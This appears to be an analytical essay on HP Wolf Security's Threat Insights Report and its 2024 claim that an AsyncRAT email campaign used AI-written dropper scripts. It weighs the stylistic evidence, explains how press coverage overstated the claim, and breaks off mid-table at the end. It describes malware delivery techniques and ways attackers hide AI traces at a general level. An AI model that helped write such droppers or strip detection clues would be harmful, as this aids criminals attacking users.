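# The HP Wolf Security Threat Insights Report and its findings on AI-written malware

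## How HP gathers the data and what it sells

HP Inc., the American maker of PCs and printers, publishes the HP Wolf Security Threat Insights Report every quarter for company security teams. In it, HP's threat research team describes malware (malicious software) and phishing (messages that trick people into opening a harmful file or giving up a password) that HP's security products caught on customers' computers. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024), the September edition, reached a wider audience because the team judged it "highly likely" that an attacker had used generative AI to write the scripts in one email campaign. How much that finding can support depends first on where HP gets its data, and HP also uses those data to sell products.

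Each edition covers a quarter that has already ended. HP Wolf Security (2024) published the September edition on 24 September, and it covers April to June, so its newest events were twelve weeks old and its oldest nearly six months old. HP Wolf Security (2026) published the June 2026 edition on 11 June, and it covers January to March. The delay matters more for AI-written malware than for most other malware. HP caught the suspect scripts in early June 2024, so they can only reflect the AI models that attackers had by then.

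Bromium, a Californian start-up that protected PCs by running risky files inside small virtual machines, published the first edition in May 2019. Wright (2019), in *Introducing the Bromium Threat Insights Report*, explained that it drew on threats that customers had chosen to share. Bromium had earlier published a half-yearly threat report, for which *Ransomware Usage Explodes While App, Browser and Plug-In Vulnerabilities Increase* (2016) is the press release. *Reducing Enterprise Cyber Complexity with Application Isolation and Actionable Intelligence* (2021), an HP white paper for US government buyers, says that HP licensed Bromium's technology in 2016 and that the first PCs with HP's version, HP Sure Click, followed in 2017. HP (2019) announced its purchase of Bromium on 19 September 2019.

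The report was monthly when *Now Available* (Morales, 2019) introduced the second edition, but the *HP-Bromium Threat Insights Report, October 2020* (Holland, 2020) covered a full quarter. The report kept the Bromium name into the spring of 2021, the year HP gathered its security products under the Wolf Security brand.

### From a click to a record

Most of the data come from HP Sure Click, which runs on endpoints (users' devices, such as PCs). Holland (2025), in *From x86-64 to ARM*, interviewed Kris Uchronski, an HP research director, about how it works. During its initial setup, Sure Click boots a complete Windows virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), opens programs such as Word and Chrome in it, and suspends the result as a template. When the user later opens a document or clicks a link, Sure Click clones the template. The clone, called a micro-VM, makes private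 copies only of the parts of memory and disk that change, so it starts in a fraction of a second. Each micro-VM holds one task, and when the user closes the task, Sure Click destroys the micro-VM and any malware in it.

HP says Sure Click isolates content including email attachments, links in mail and chat, browser downloads and files from USB drives. It isolates them because they come from outside, without first judging whether they are malicious.

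Malware can therefore run inside a micro-VM, and a typical attack has several stages. The file that the victim opens is often only a dropper, a script or program that installs the payload, which does the final harm. Two types of payload recur in HP's reports. A remote access trojan, or RAT, lets the attacker control the computer; AsyncRAT, the payload in the 2024 campaign, is a free, open-source one. An infostealer collects data such as passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallet files and sends it to the attacker. Attackers also try to hide the early stages. They obfuscate the code, making it deliberately hard to read, and some use HTML smuggling, in which a web page carries the malicious file in disguise and the victim's computer assembles it.

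Sure Click monitors the micro-VM while this happens. Each micro-VM holds a single document or program, so odd behaviour stands out and sets off an alert. Rosen, a product manager at Bromium, acknowledged in *Threat Forwarding Augments Threat Intelligence with Automated Triage and Categorization* (2019) that some alerts turn out to be harmless. He also wrote that most customers let the micro-VM continue after an alert, so the recording goes on.

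The alert goes to the customer's own management server. It goes on to HP only if the customer has opted in to a feature called Threat Forwarding, and even then the customer can withhold the suspect file. Records that security software sends back to its maker are called telemetry. HP's analysts sort these records, remove false alarms, identify the malware families and choose the campaigns that the report will describe.

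As Wright explained, this arrangement has an advantage over a product that blocks malware before it runs. When a product blocks a sample, the defender has the file but knows little about what it would have done. Analysts can run the file later in a laboratory, but by then the attackers may have lost or moved their servers, making the later stages of the attack unavailable. A micro-VM records the attack when the user encounters it, while those servers are probably still responding.

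HP's record of an attack is not always complete. In the 2024 AsyncRAT case, HP had the attachment but not the email that contained its password, so the analysts had to crack the password before they could read the scripts. Some malware also checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. HP Wolf Security (2026) describes ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) that did this.

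### What the sample leaves out

HP's sample contains only threats that reached the PC of an HP customer who shares data. Mail filters, web filters and cautious users had already removed others, and nobody can work out from HP's records what proportion they removed. The customers are also unrepresentative of computer users in general, because Sure Click Enterprise is a product for organisations. The white paper lists experience with US defence bodies, British and German police forces and the Canadian government, among others. HP (2024) referred to data from "millions of endpoints", but the September 2024 edition doesn't give the number of threats or sharing customers, or a breakdown by country or industry.

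HP's analysts then make a second selection by writing up the campaigns they find notable. The September 2024 edition has four: fake PDF tools that hijack the victim's browser, the AsyncRAT emails, image files containing malicious scripts, and a change of file type by Aggah, a known group of attackers. Most were chosen for their novelty. The first AI-written script is more newsworthy than the fiftieth, so the number of AI cases in each edition cannot be used to identify a trend or estimate a rate for malware in general. A single well-recorded case can still show that the attack existed outside a laboratory and reached a customer's PC.

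### The headline percentages

Each edition also has a page of statistics on everything Sure Click caught, notable or not. The table compares the second quarter of 2024 with two later quarters. The figures for the end of 2025 come mainly from *HP Wolf Security Report Finds Attackers More Industrious Than Ever* (Reutsky, 2026), an analyst's summary of HP's March 2026 edition.

| | April–June 2024 | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
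|---|---|---|---|
| Email, share of all threats | 61% | 58% | 57% |
| Browser downloads, share of all threats | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| Other routes, such as USB drives, share of all threats | 21% | 19% | 19% |
| Archives, such as ZIP files, share of all threats | 39% | 36% | 38% |
| Email threats that had passed a gateway scanner, share of email threats | at least 12% | at least 14% | at least 11% |

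The archive row overlaps with the three routes above it, because an archive can arrive by email or by download. Attackers like archives partly because a password stops scanners from inspecting the contents.

These figures are all shares, so without totals they don't show whether the number of threats arriving by each route rose or fell. Email's share rose by 8 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2024, while the share from browser downloads fell by 7 points and the share from other routes fell by 1. Attackers may have sent more malicious email, or they may have sent the same amount while the number of malicious downloads dropped.

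HP found that at least 12% of the email threats that Sure Click caught in the second quarter of 2024 had got past one or more email gateway scanners, which check messages for threats before they reach a user's inbox. This figure is easy to misread as the gateways' failure rate, which would be a share of all the malicious messages they examined. HP cannot calculate that rate because it never sees the messages the gateways stopped.

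HP's figure for the share of email threats that passed a gateway can differ widely from the gateway's failure rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a gateway examines 10,000 malicious messages and lets 12 through, while 88 more reach users by a route with no gateway, such as private webmail. If Sure Click catches all 100, HP's figure is 12%, although the gateway failed only 0.12% of the time. If the gateway had examined only 24 malicious messages and let 12 through, with the other 88 unchanged, HP's figure would still be 12%, but the failure rate would be 50%.

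HP does not explain how the remaining 88% of email threats arrived. Some of them may also have passed a scanner without HP being able to tell, since it gives its figure as "at least" 12%. That figure does not fit well with the report's standard description of its data as threats that "have evaded detection tools", because HP documents a failed gateway for only about one email threat in eight. Sure Click isolates files whether or not another product would have recognised them, so an ordinary antivirus program might have stopped some of the rest.

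Writers who repeat these figures tend to leave out the qualifications. Reutsky wrongly called the 14% a "gateway bypass rate". The page description of *Criminals are using emoji-filled AI-coded scripts to steal crypto wallets* (Udinmwen, 2026) reduces the next quarter's figure to "11% of email threats sailed past gateway scanners", which a reader would naturally take to mean that gateways miss one malicious email in nine.

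The number shows no obvious trend. It was 12% in both of the first two quarters of 2024, 11% in the third quarter of 2025, 14% in the fourth and 11% again in the first quarter of 2026. Differences this small could come from better or worse gateways, a change in which customers share data, or chance.

### HP's commercial interest

HP sells a remedy for the problem its report documents. Organisations can buy isolation as HP Sure Click Enterprise or HP Wolf Pro Security, while HP Sure Access Enterprise isolates sensitive applications. These products compete with tools that try to recognise and block malware, so every account of malware evading such tools is a reason to buy isolation.

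Ian Pratt co-founded Bromium and now heads security for HP's personal systems business. In an HP announcement carried by Gadgets Magazine, he said the report for the last quarter of 2020 "highlights the deficiencies in traditional defenses that rely on detection". In the September 2024 press release, he advised businesses to isolate risky activities such as opening attachments.

Wright insisted at the 2019 launch that "This isn't a marketing document", which was about half right. Bromium's *Threat Insights Report* (2019), the edition Wright was introducing, told readers which Bromium settings to switch on. It also advised them to lock down macros (small programs inside Office documents), which requires no purchase, and pointed them to Australian government guidance on how to do it. Later editions have a similar mix. The 2024 edition closes with advice on getting the most out of HP's software,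 and the June 2026 edition recommends Sure Access Enterprise in the middle of its analysis of an attack.

HP's commercial interest doesn't make the technical findings false, and they are detailed enough for other researchers to check. The interest is more likely to affect which material HP includes. For example, the 2024 pages on the fake PDF tools reproduce a result from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines, showing that none of them flagged the installer. This is fair to report, but it is also the kind of example a company selling isolation products would look for.

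In its boldest sales claim, HP stated in September 2024 that customers had clicked on over 40 billion email attachments, web pages and downloads "with no reported breaches". By June 2026 HP Wolf Security had raised the number to more than 60 billion isolated activities. HP's footnotes suggest that both totals are estimates rather than direct counts. HP derived an earlier figure of 8 billion, in the 2021 white paper, from the number of active users and their average habits. The June 2026 footnote refers to assumptions from HP's internal analysis of customer reports and its installed base, and it cites no outside test.

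Even an exact total would be weak evidence of protection, because the great majority of clicks are harmless. Judging protection would require knowing how many malicious files ran in micro-VMs and how many of those got out. The claim gives only the second number, as zero, and counts only reported breaches, so it would leave out any that customers didn't notice or didn't report. The 2026 edition narrows the claim to breaches "resulting from those isolated activities", which excludes attacks that came in some other way. The press release for the same edition, as reproduced in Digital IT News' *HP Research*, kept the looser wording about customers' clicks.

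Even so, the claim may well be true. To escape from a micro-VM, malware has to defeat the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart with the processor's help. A criminal sending mass email would probably not use such a valuable technique. Uchronski, speaking to Holland as an engineer, was more careful than the advertising, saying that the "attack surface still exists" but is much smaller in a well-designed hypervisor than in a general-purpose operating system.

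## The 2024 AsyncRAT campaign and the case for AI authorship

In early June 2024, HP Sure Click isolated an email attachment, a French-language HTML file (the format of web pages) posing as an invoice. Opening it in a browser brought up a password prompt. HP's analysts recognised this as HTML smuggling, in which a web page carries a hidden file. Most attackers who use this technique put the file in an encrypted archive first, but according to the September 2024 edition, this attacker had encrypted it within the page's own JavaScript code. The attacker had implemented AES, a standard strong cipher, without mistakes, so only the correct password would unlock the file.

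Without the email, HP's analysts had to guess the password. They worked out from clues in the code that the hidden file had to be a ZIP archive. They assumed the password was fairly simple and had a computer try passwords until one worked.

SecurityWeek's *AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild*, based on interviews with two of HP's researchers, gives a different account of the encryption. It quotes Patrick Schläpfer, a principal threat researcher at HP, as saying that the attacker put "the AES decryption key in JavaScript within the attachment". HP's written account is more coherent, because if the key had been there, HP would not have needed to guess the password and the attacker would have had no reason to ask the victim for one. Schläpfer may have meant the decryption code, not the key. The discrepancy doesn't affect the question of who wrote the scripts, but it is a reason for some caution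 about details that only SecurityWeek reports.

The archive contained a script in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. This set off scripts in JavaScript and PowerShell, and the last stage started AsyncRAT, which can record a victim's screen and keystrokes. AsyncRAT is free, so the attacker only had to supply a way to deliver it. HP's claim about AI authorship covers only the VBScript and the JavaScript it installed, not the PowerShell script, the encrypted web page or AsyncRAT itself.

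### The clues

The analysts were surprised that the attacker had not obfuscated either script. The attacker had also left comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores) throughout, explaining even simple steps. HP's other clues were the scripts' regular structure, the consistent comments for each function, and the names chosen for functions and variables, which HP called "native language" names in its press release. SecurityWeek reported that the script was in French, an unusual choice among malware writers.

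The use of French is probably the weakest of these clues. A chatbot prompted in French will often write comments and names in French, but so will a French-speaking programmer. The language is therefore some evidence of who ran the campaign or whom they targeted, but very little evidence of whether they used AI.

Academic work on detecting AI-written code uses much the same list. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test set for such detectors, prompts a language model to look for dense comments, template-like phrasing, a summary for each function, descriptive names and tidy formatting. Style carries some information, but less than one might expect. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a detector built on ratios of stylistic features, which scored 67.35 out of 100 in a research competition.

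Tidy layout is especially weak evidence by itself. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a classifier given only the code's spacing scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

HP's clues are also correlated. A person who explains every step in a comment will probably choose descriptive names and lay the code out neatly too. Four such clues are therefore stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than four unrelated clues would be.

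HP also ran a small test, which only SecurityWeek reports. The researchers used their own generative AI tool to produce a script whose structure and comments were very similar to those in the attacker's. SecurityWeek called the result "not absolute proof" but said the researchers were confident. It did not report which model they used, what they asked for or how many attempts they made.

### Weighing the clues

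Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show what the test adds. In its odds form it reads:

odds of AI authorship given the clues = odds before seeing the clues × (share of AI-written scripts with the clues ÷ share of human-written scripts with the clues)

HP published none of the quantities on the right-hand side, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose that in mid-2024 AI wrote one malicious script in ten, which makes the starting odds 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of AI-written scripts and 2% of human-written ones show HP's clues. Out of 1,000 malicious scripts, 60 of the 100 written by AI would show the clues, as would 18 of the 900 written by people. A script picked at random from those 78 would have a 77% chance of being AI-written.

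If 10% of human-written scripts show the clues, 90 of the 900 human-written scripts will have them instead of 18, and the chance of AI authorship falls to 40%. The clues are still evidence of AI authorship, since they raise the probability from 10%, but 40% is too low to call "highly likely".

HP's test is evidence about the share of AI-written scripts that show the clues. It shows that an AI tool can produce a script like the attacker's and suggests that such scripts are fairly typical of AI, but it doesn't measure how often people write them. The table shows how much that frequency matters, using the same invented starting odds. Its last two rows assume that every AI-written script shows the clues, which is the most a test of this kind could establish.

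| AI-written scripts with the clues | Human-written scripts with the clues | The clues multiply the odds by | Probability of AI authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 77% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| 100% | 2% | 50 | 85% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 53% |

If 10% of human-written scripts show the clues, even a perfect result from HP's test raises the probability of AI authorship only from 40% to 53%. If only 2% of human-written scripts show them, the probability rises from 40% to 77%. To reach 90% with these starting odds and the 60% figure, fewer than about 0.75% of human-written scripts, or one in 135, could show the clues.

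The starting odds are uncertain as well. VirusTotal's *How AI is shaping malware analysis* (2023) reported that its researchers had searched 12 to 15 months of samples for signs of AI-generated malware and found no strong indicators. This suggests that the starting odds were low in late 2023, but the evidence isn't very strong. VirusTotal also said that tracing where source code comes from is hard, so its researchers could have missed a good deal.

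### How often people write such scripts

HP gave no figure for how often human-written malware contains comments, but the September 2024 edition states that genuine comments are rare in malware because attackers want their code to be as hard to understand as possible. HP's analysts read a lot of malware, so their impression deserves weight. Proofpoint, another security company, provides some support for it. Its *Security Brief* describes a March 2024 campaign in which a criminal group known as TA547 sent fake invoices to dozens of German organisations. One script used in the campaign had a grammatically correct and very specific comment above each component. Proofpoint suspected AI partly because neither attackers nor legitimate programmers commonly write that way.

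Studies of malware source code give a more mixed picture. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) measured 456 samples from 1975 to 2016, before chatbots could have written them. The median sample had about one line of comment for every nine lines of code, and the paper reports no noticeable difference from ordinary open-source software. OmegaRAT, a remote access trojan from 2014, had more lines of comment than of code.

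In *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026) found that comments made up 13% of the lines in their median malware project, compared with 26% to 29% in three groups of legitimate projects. Like HP, they suggested that malware authors leave out comments to avoid helping analysts.

So malware authors do write comments, though perhaps fewer than other programmers. This doesn't refute HP, because HP was describing malware as it arrives on PCs, which neither study measured. Both mostly used source code that had leaked or that its authors had shared. Much of it was in compiled languages, and compilers discard comments, so victims never receive them. But a script reaches the victim as source text, with any comments the attacker didn't remove. The studies also didn't count how many samples had a comment on nearly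 every step, which is much rarer than having some comments.

HP could have estimated how often human-written scripts show the same clues by checking scripts in its own archive from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *From Tokens to Files* recommends testing any detector this way, on human code that predates widespread AI assistance. Its own detector wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of human-written blocks of code and 17% of single lines, error rates about ten times as high as for whole files. HP judged whole scripts, which helps its case, but the September 2024 edition shows only an excerpt from the VBScript and none of the JavaScript.

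### Other explanations

A beginner might have written the comments as notes while learning. HP's researchers themselves thought the attack was basic, and SecurityWeek suggested that a newcomer may have left the comments in through inexperience. If the attacker was a newcomer, the script should be compared with other newcomers' scripts, which probably explain simple steps more often than those of experienced criminals. But a learner's notes tend to be patchy, and HP found the comments consistent. That consistency is probably the best of HP's clues, though it can't be confirmed from a short excerpt.

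The attacker might instead have copied code from a tutorial, where authors explain each step. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a detector that classified heavily commented GPT-4 code as human because it resembled a human tutorial. System administrators have legitimate reasons to carry out the individual steps in the scripts HP found, such as saving a setting or scheduling a task in Windows, so tutorials for them exist. However, code combined from several tutorials would probably mix styles and names, unless one author had covered the whole chain.

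A third possibility is that the code came from a template that criminals share or sell, with comments to help the next user adapt it. Code reuse is common in malware. Calleja and colleagues found 984 genuine cases of copied code among 115 malware projects in C and C++. HP's analysts might have recognised a widely used template, but they could easily have missed a new or obscure one.

In the German case, Proofpoint allowed that TA547 might have used AI to write or rewrite its script, or might have copied it from someone else who had. The same possibilities apply to HP's campaign. AI had some part in the code in all of them, but an attacker who copied the script may never have used an AI tool. If the attacker had asked a chatbot to tidy and annotate a script that already worked, the comments would be AI-written but the malicious logic would not. HP's wording, "written with the help of GenAI",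 is broad enough to include this last case.

AI involvement in writing the malware is more likely than not. All the clues fit AI, a test reproduced them, and analysts at two companies regarded such thorough comments as unusual in human work. The Stack's *GenAI malware has been discovered in the wild, researchers claim* quotes a critic on Reddit who called AI authorship "speculative at best", which is too harsh. Whether AI authorship is "highly likely" depends on how rare such scripts are among human attackers, especially inexperienced ones, and HP gave its judgement on that without a figure.

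### Which attackers the method can find

An attacker who deletes the comments removes most of the evidence. Obfuscation does the same, since it usually replaces the descriptive names too. SecurityWeek acknowledged that without the comments it would be almost impossible to tell whether AI had written the script. An attacker may also be able to avoid comments by telling the model to leave them out. Researchers gave AI models that instruction for *MultiAIGCD* (2025), another set of code samples for testing detectors, and most of the resulting samples had no comments.

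HP's method therefore finds only attackers who use AI carelessly, so any count based on it will be too low by an unknown amount. SecurityWeek thought more experienced attackers were probably already using AI without leaving traces. This is a reasonable guess, but the absence of traces can't be evidence for it, because attackers who don't use AI leave no traces either.

The effect also distorts the picture of who uses AI. If analysts can recognise AI-written malware only when its author forgot to clean it up, the cases they find will tend to look like the work of novices, whatever the real mix of users. HP concluded that AI is "lowering the bar for cybercriminals", and the case does look like an example of that, but analysts using this method would have found a similar-looking case even if most of the criminals using AI were experts.

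Careless attackers are not necessarily unskilled, however. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, interviewed Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel who is known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. Hutchins had analysed code from a government-backed hacking group and found it full of emojis, which he considered a telltale sign of AI. His colleague Aaron Walton still relied on emojis and abundant comments to spot AI-written scripts two years after HP's case, and Arctic Wolf, another security company, has built detection rules on similar clues. Many attackers evidently still don't bother to remove these clues, perhaps because the malware works just as well without the cleanup.

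### From one campaign to a general claim

HP directly observed only an email campaign aimed at French speakers, which reached at least one customer's PC and carried thoroughly commented scripts that led to AsyncRAT. HP inferred AI authorship from the style of those scripts, then made the broader claim that the activity "shows how GenAI is accelerating attacks".

One campaign cannot show that AI is accelerating attacks. That would require a comparison, such as how long attackers take to prepare a campaign with and without AI, or how many attacks occurred before and after they adopted it. HP had neither. It didn't say how long the attacker had taken, how many people had received the email or whether anyone outside its own customer base had been infected, and it didn't name an AI model. The summary that describes attacks as accelerating also says that evidence of attackers writing malicious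 code with AI had been "limited" until then.

Alex Holland, who leads HP's threat research with Schläpfer, was more restrained, telling SecurityWeek that "this is a low grade attack." He pointed out that AsyncRAT is freely available, that HTML smuggling takes no programming expertise and that the attacker needed only one server to control infected machines.

Holland's assessment raises the possibility that the attacker didn't need AI. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024), Vicente Diaz, a threat intelligence strategist at Google, told a security conference a few weeks before HP caught the campaign that language models might lower the bar for making malware, but that "the bar is pretty low" already and most attackers can manage without AI. Someone spreading AsyncRAT in 2024 could have adapted another criminal's scripts, as malware authors had been doing for decades.

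Only the error-free encryption in the attack suggests some competence. SecurityWeek asked whether AI had helped with that too, but had no answer from HP. If AI wrote the encryption, it may have given a novice something they could not have built alone. But the attacker might equally have copied it from a published example, or been a better programmer than the rest of the attack suggests.

Hutchins tried to get malware out of AI models while acting as if he had no skill, and the results tended not to work. HP describes a chain that ran all the way to its payload, which might suggest that the attacker had some ability. But the attacker had a much easier job than building malware from nothing, because AsyncRAT was ready-made and only the delivery scripts were missing. A chatbot of 2024 could plausibly have written those for a beginner.

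In the German case, Proofpoint concluded that the suspected AI-written script had not changed what the malware did or how well security tools defended against it. HP reported no such change in the French campaign. If AI made a difference there, it was probably to the attacker's time and effort, which HP could not measure from a file caught on a customer's PC.

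## How the claim changed as it was reported

HP announced the September 2024 edition at its Imagine event on the day the edition came out. The press release was headlined "HP Wolf Security Uncovers Evidence of Attackers Using AI to Generate Malware". In the edition itself, HP Wolf Security used a milder heading, "Generative AI assisting malware developers in the wild", and judged it "highly likely" that the attacker had used AI to develop two scripts. The press release headline omits "likely", although "evidence" is still weaker than proof. The bigger change is from assisting developers to generating malware, which most readers would take to mean that AI had produced the whole program.

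HP opened its press release by promising to reveal "how attackers are using generative AI to help write malicious code", as if several attackers were known to be doing so. Further down, HP described the malware more cautiously as "believed to have been written with the help of GenAI". A journalist working only from the release could have presented the use of AI as either suspected or established, and quoted HP correctly in both cases.

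Schläpfer argued in the release that speculation about attackers using AI was common but evidence had been scarce, "so this finding is significant". One good case is worth more when there are few others, but the reason for the scarcity matters. If attackers rarely used AI, any given script was unlikely to be AI-written, and HP needed stronger evidence to show that this one was. If analysts had been failing to recognise AI-written scripts, HP might have found an early example of a much more common practice, but that would also suggest that such scripts are hard to tell from human ones.

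Schläpfer added that AI allows "novices without coding skills" to launch "more damaging attacks". The campaign offers little evidence that AI makes attacks more damaging, since its payload was a freely available trojan.

### The news coverage

SecurityWeek did the most reporting of its own. Its headline is more categorical than HP's, but it interviewed both lead researchers and published the doubts along with the claim. It also quoted Holland saying that HP had not seen "definitive proof" before and that "now we have a data point". "Data point" fairly describes one campaign, but readers could easily take it to mean that HP had now found definitive proof, because the two phrases appear so close together.

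Most other outlets relied on what HP had published. The Stack wrote that the malware "appears to have been created" by AI and quoted HP's "highly likely". It also reported readers' objections, including one that every antivirus program would block malware this simple. BetaNews stated the claim as fact in its headline, *Attackers use GenAI to write malicious code*, but kept HP's phrase "believed to have been written" in the first sentence. The trade magazine Intelligent CISO reprinted HP's release almost word for word, under HP's headline.

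The headline and article differ most in TechRadar's *AI-written malware is here, and going after victims already*. The subheading refers to the "first concrete evidence", but the writer is sceptical in the article itself, writing that HP's researchers "claim" to have found evidence, that AI "probably" helped with the scripts, and that a novice would still need significant knowledge to carry out an attack.

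Dark Reading's *GenAI Writes Malicious Code to Spread AsyncRAT* opens by stating that attackers "have used" generative AI to write malicious code, and quotes HP's "strong clues" only later. It also altered a quotation. HP's sentence ends with AI lowering the bar "for cybercriminals to infect endpoints", but the article added "or malicious files before they even reach someone's inbox" inside the quotation marks. Those words appear in neither HP's edition nor its release, and they make little sense, since a malicious file doesn't need to be infected. The addition looks like an editing slip, but readers would have taken the words as HP's.

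In *Cybercrime*, the German technology publisher heise wrote that HP's edition shows criminals are "increasingly" using generative AI to develop malware, but one campaign could not show an increase. HP is partly to blame, because its line about AI "accelerating attacks" invites this reading. In the body of the article, heise wrote only that the criminals "apparently" used AI.

Some accounts also described the victims differently. HP reported a campaign aimed at French speakers, but Apostol (2024), in *AI-Generated Malware Emerges in Targeted Cyber Attacks*, wrote of "targeted attacks, notably against users in France". Security researchers usually call an attack targeted when the attacker has picked particular people or organisations, whereas a fake invoice in French could go to anyone who reads the language, in France or elsewhere. Apostol did keep the word "likely" when describing AI's role.

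The least careful accounts came from further outside the security press. MSPoweruser's *Be careful, generative AI now used to create malware for cyberattacks* refers to "sophisticated malware", whereas Holland had called the attack "low grade". Keypoint Intelligence, an analyst firm, wrote "now we have proof" and added that AI was making criminals better at evading security measures, but the attacker in HP's case had not even obfuscated the scripts.

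### Dropper and payload

"AI-generated malware" is also a vague description of HP's finding, because it could mean a dropper or a payload. HP attributed only parts of the dropper to AI.

The difference matters because a payload is harder to make than a dropper. A criminal can often copy a dropper, but a payload such as a remote access trojan has to stay in contact with its operator and carry out many kinds of command. An AI model that writes a dropper mostly saves its user some work. A model that could write a good new payload might give an unskilled attacker malware that antivirus companies had never seen, though many attackers would have little need for it because AsyncRAT is free.

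In its first sentence, SecurityWeek distinguished the payload from the code that delivered it, describing "a standard malware payload delivered by an AI-generated dropper". Proofpoint had already made the same distinction in its account of the TA547 campaign.

Holland told SecurityWeek that AI-written payloads would "certainly happen within the next couple of years". Sixteen months later, Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026) described a phishing campaign by Konni, a group linked to North Korea. The campaign's payload was a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer, and Check Point judged that AI had generated it. If so, Holland's forecast came true within the period he gave.

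### Other companies' reports

By the end of 2024, the finding had reached other security companies' publications. Kroll's *Q3 2024 Threat Landscape Report* (Iacono, Wojcieszek and Glass, 2024) includes it in a timeline of the quarter's events as "AI-generated malware is discovered delivering ASYNCRAT via phishing emails". The entry omits the word "likely" and is listed under September, when HP published, although HP had caught the malware in June. The report's recommendations use this single example as evidence of a trend, saying that AI "continues its rise as yet another weapon" for attackers.

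Kroll links to an article on the news site Security Affairs instead of to HP. *A generative artificial intelligence malware used in phishing attacks* (Paganini, 2024) first states as fact that generative AI produced the dropper, then quotes HP's "highly likely" passage in full. Paganini seems to have drawn on SecurityWeek, since the article repeats the doubtful detail about the decryption key that SecurityWeek got from its interview with Schläpfer.

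Kroll's entry was therefore probably three steps away from HP's edition. The doubt still appeared in both intermediate articles, so Kroll's team could have kept it. SC Media did keep it in a short item based on the same Security Affairs article, writing that the comments indicated "the likelihood" of AI use.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, publishes a monthly ranking of the most common malware. In the September ranking, Check Point (2024) reported that "researchers discovered that threat actors likely used AI" to develop a script that delivers AsyncRAT, but did not say whose researchers they were. A reader could easily assume that they were Check Point's own and that a second company had confirmed HP's finding.

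That is probably wrong. Check Point showed no sample and cited no clues beyond those HP had already published. Its description closely matches the campaign HP reported, including the HTML smuggling, password, VBScript and well-structured, commented code. Check Point also described a password-protected ZIP file, which is the usual method but not the one this attacker used. Apostol's article of 25 September makes the same mistake, which suggests that Check Point was working from press coverage. Check Point may have seen a separate, similar campaign, but without a sample its ranking shouldn't count as independent evidence.

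Check Point kept the word "likely" when describing the script as AI-written, but was much less cautious in its wider conclusions. It wrote of "a growing trend" of unskilled criminals using AI and headlined a "shift towards AI-driven malware tactics". It also mentioned AsyncRAT's tenth place in the ranking in the same sentence as the AI script, which might suggest that AI had contributed to that position. The ranking covers AsyncRAT however it is delivered, and Check Point offered no evidence that the script had affected its place. Check Point Research's summary of the week's news, *14th October* (2024), repeated the "shift" and the "likely" but left out the clues readers needed to judge either claim.

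*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), an academic test of how well language models extract useful intelligence from script-based malware, also cites the edition. The edition is relevant to that subject even without the claim about AI, because all four of its featured campaigns used malicious scripts.

### Who was first

HP wrote that there had been "limited evidence" of attackers using AI to write malicious code, which allows for earlier cases, and it did not claim to have found the first. Press coverage added the word "first". Dark Reading called the campaign "one of the first observed examples", and TechRadar used "first" in its subheading, although its text mentioned Proofpoint's earlier case.

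Proofpoint's finding was public by 12 April 2024, when Paganini (2024) covered it in *TA547 targets German organizations with Rhadamanthys malware*. Other reports followed before HP published its own. Expel (2024) described a script for sending phishing emails that its analysts believed to be AI-written. Symantec's *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI* covered several campaigns with different payloads. In *Hive0137 and AI-supplemented malware distribution*, Mühr and Fasulo of IBM described a tool for planting malicious code in websites and linked the tool to a prolific group of email attackers.

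| | Date | Code that looked AI-written | Judgement | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Campaign in March 2024, public by 12 April | PowerShell script that loaded an infostealer | "suspect" | No test described |
| Expel | Published in June | Script for sending phishing emails | "believe" | Compared it with other AI-written code |
| Mühr and Fasulo | File found on 20 June | Python tool with Russian comments | "likely" | Produced a similar script with an AI model |
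| Symantec | Published on 25 July | PowerShell scripts and web pages | "likely" to "highly likely" | Produced similar scripts with ChatGPT |
| HP Wolf Security | Caught in early June, published on 24 September | VBScript and JavaScript | "highly likely" | Produced a similar script with an AI tool, according to SecurityWeek |

By September, evidence was still limited but less scarce than Schläpfer's comment implied. Symantec had published a broader finding two months earlier, using much the same clues and the same kind of test. All five companies relied largely on the style of the code, so if people write thoroughly commented scripts more often than analysts think, several of these judgements could be wrong.

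Two of the cases came to light through the attackers' mistakes. In Expel's case, the attacker accidentally attached the script to the phishing emails instead of the intended file. Mühr and Fasulo thought the attackers had exposed the Python tool by briefly misconfiguring their server. Both cases fit the pattern that analysts mostly catch careless users of AI.

Proofpoint's evidence was a little weaker than HP's, since it rested on the comments alone, but the two companies differed much more in how they presented their findings. Proofpoint's headline was about German organisations and the infostealer, and did not mention AI. The company warned that AI authorship is "difficult to confirm" and told customers that its detection tools would work equally well whether or not AI had written the code. That message suits a company that sells detection, much as a warning about AI suits one that sells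 isolation. Paganini's April article still strengthened Proofpoint's cautious wording, from "suspect" to "likely", and placed the script in the group's "past campaigns", although Proofpoint had found it in the new one.

Among these companies, Proofpoint has the best claim to have been first to publish a suspected case of AI-written malware, but none of this can establish who first used AI to write malware.

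In November 2025 the press reported that Google Threat Intelligence Group had identified malware, including the PromptFlux and PromptSteal families, that sends requests to a language model while it runs. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google's researchers considered this the first known case of AI-powered malware in a real attack. The scripts HP caught, which had made similar headlines in September 2024, did not need AI once written, and HP had to infer its role from their style. Malware that calls a model as it runs has to contain the instructions for doing so, which gives analysts much more direct evidence that AI is involved.

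## What later editions and larger datasets show

Three of the six later editions in the table include a finding that AI had probably helped to write malware.

| Edition | When HP caught the threats | What HP reported about AI |
|---|---|---|
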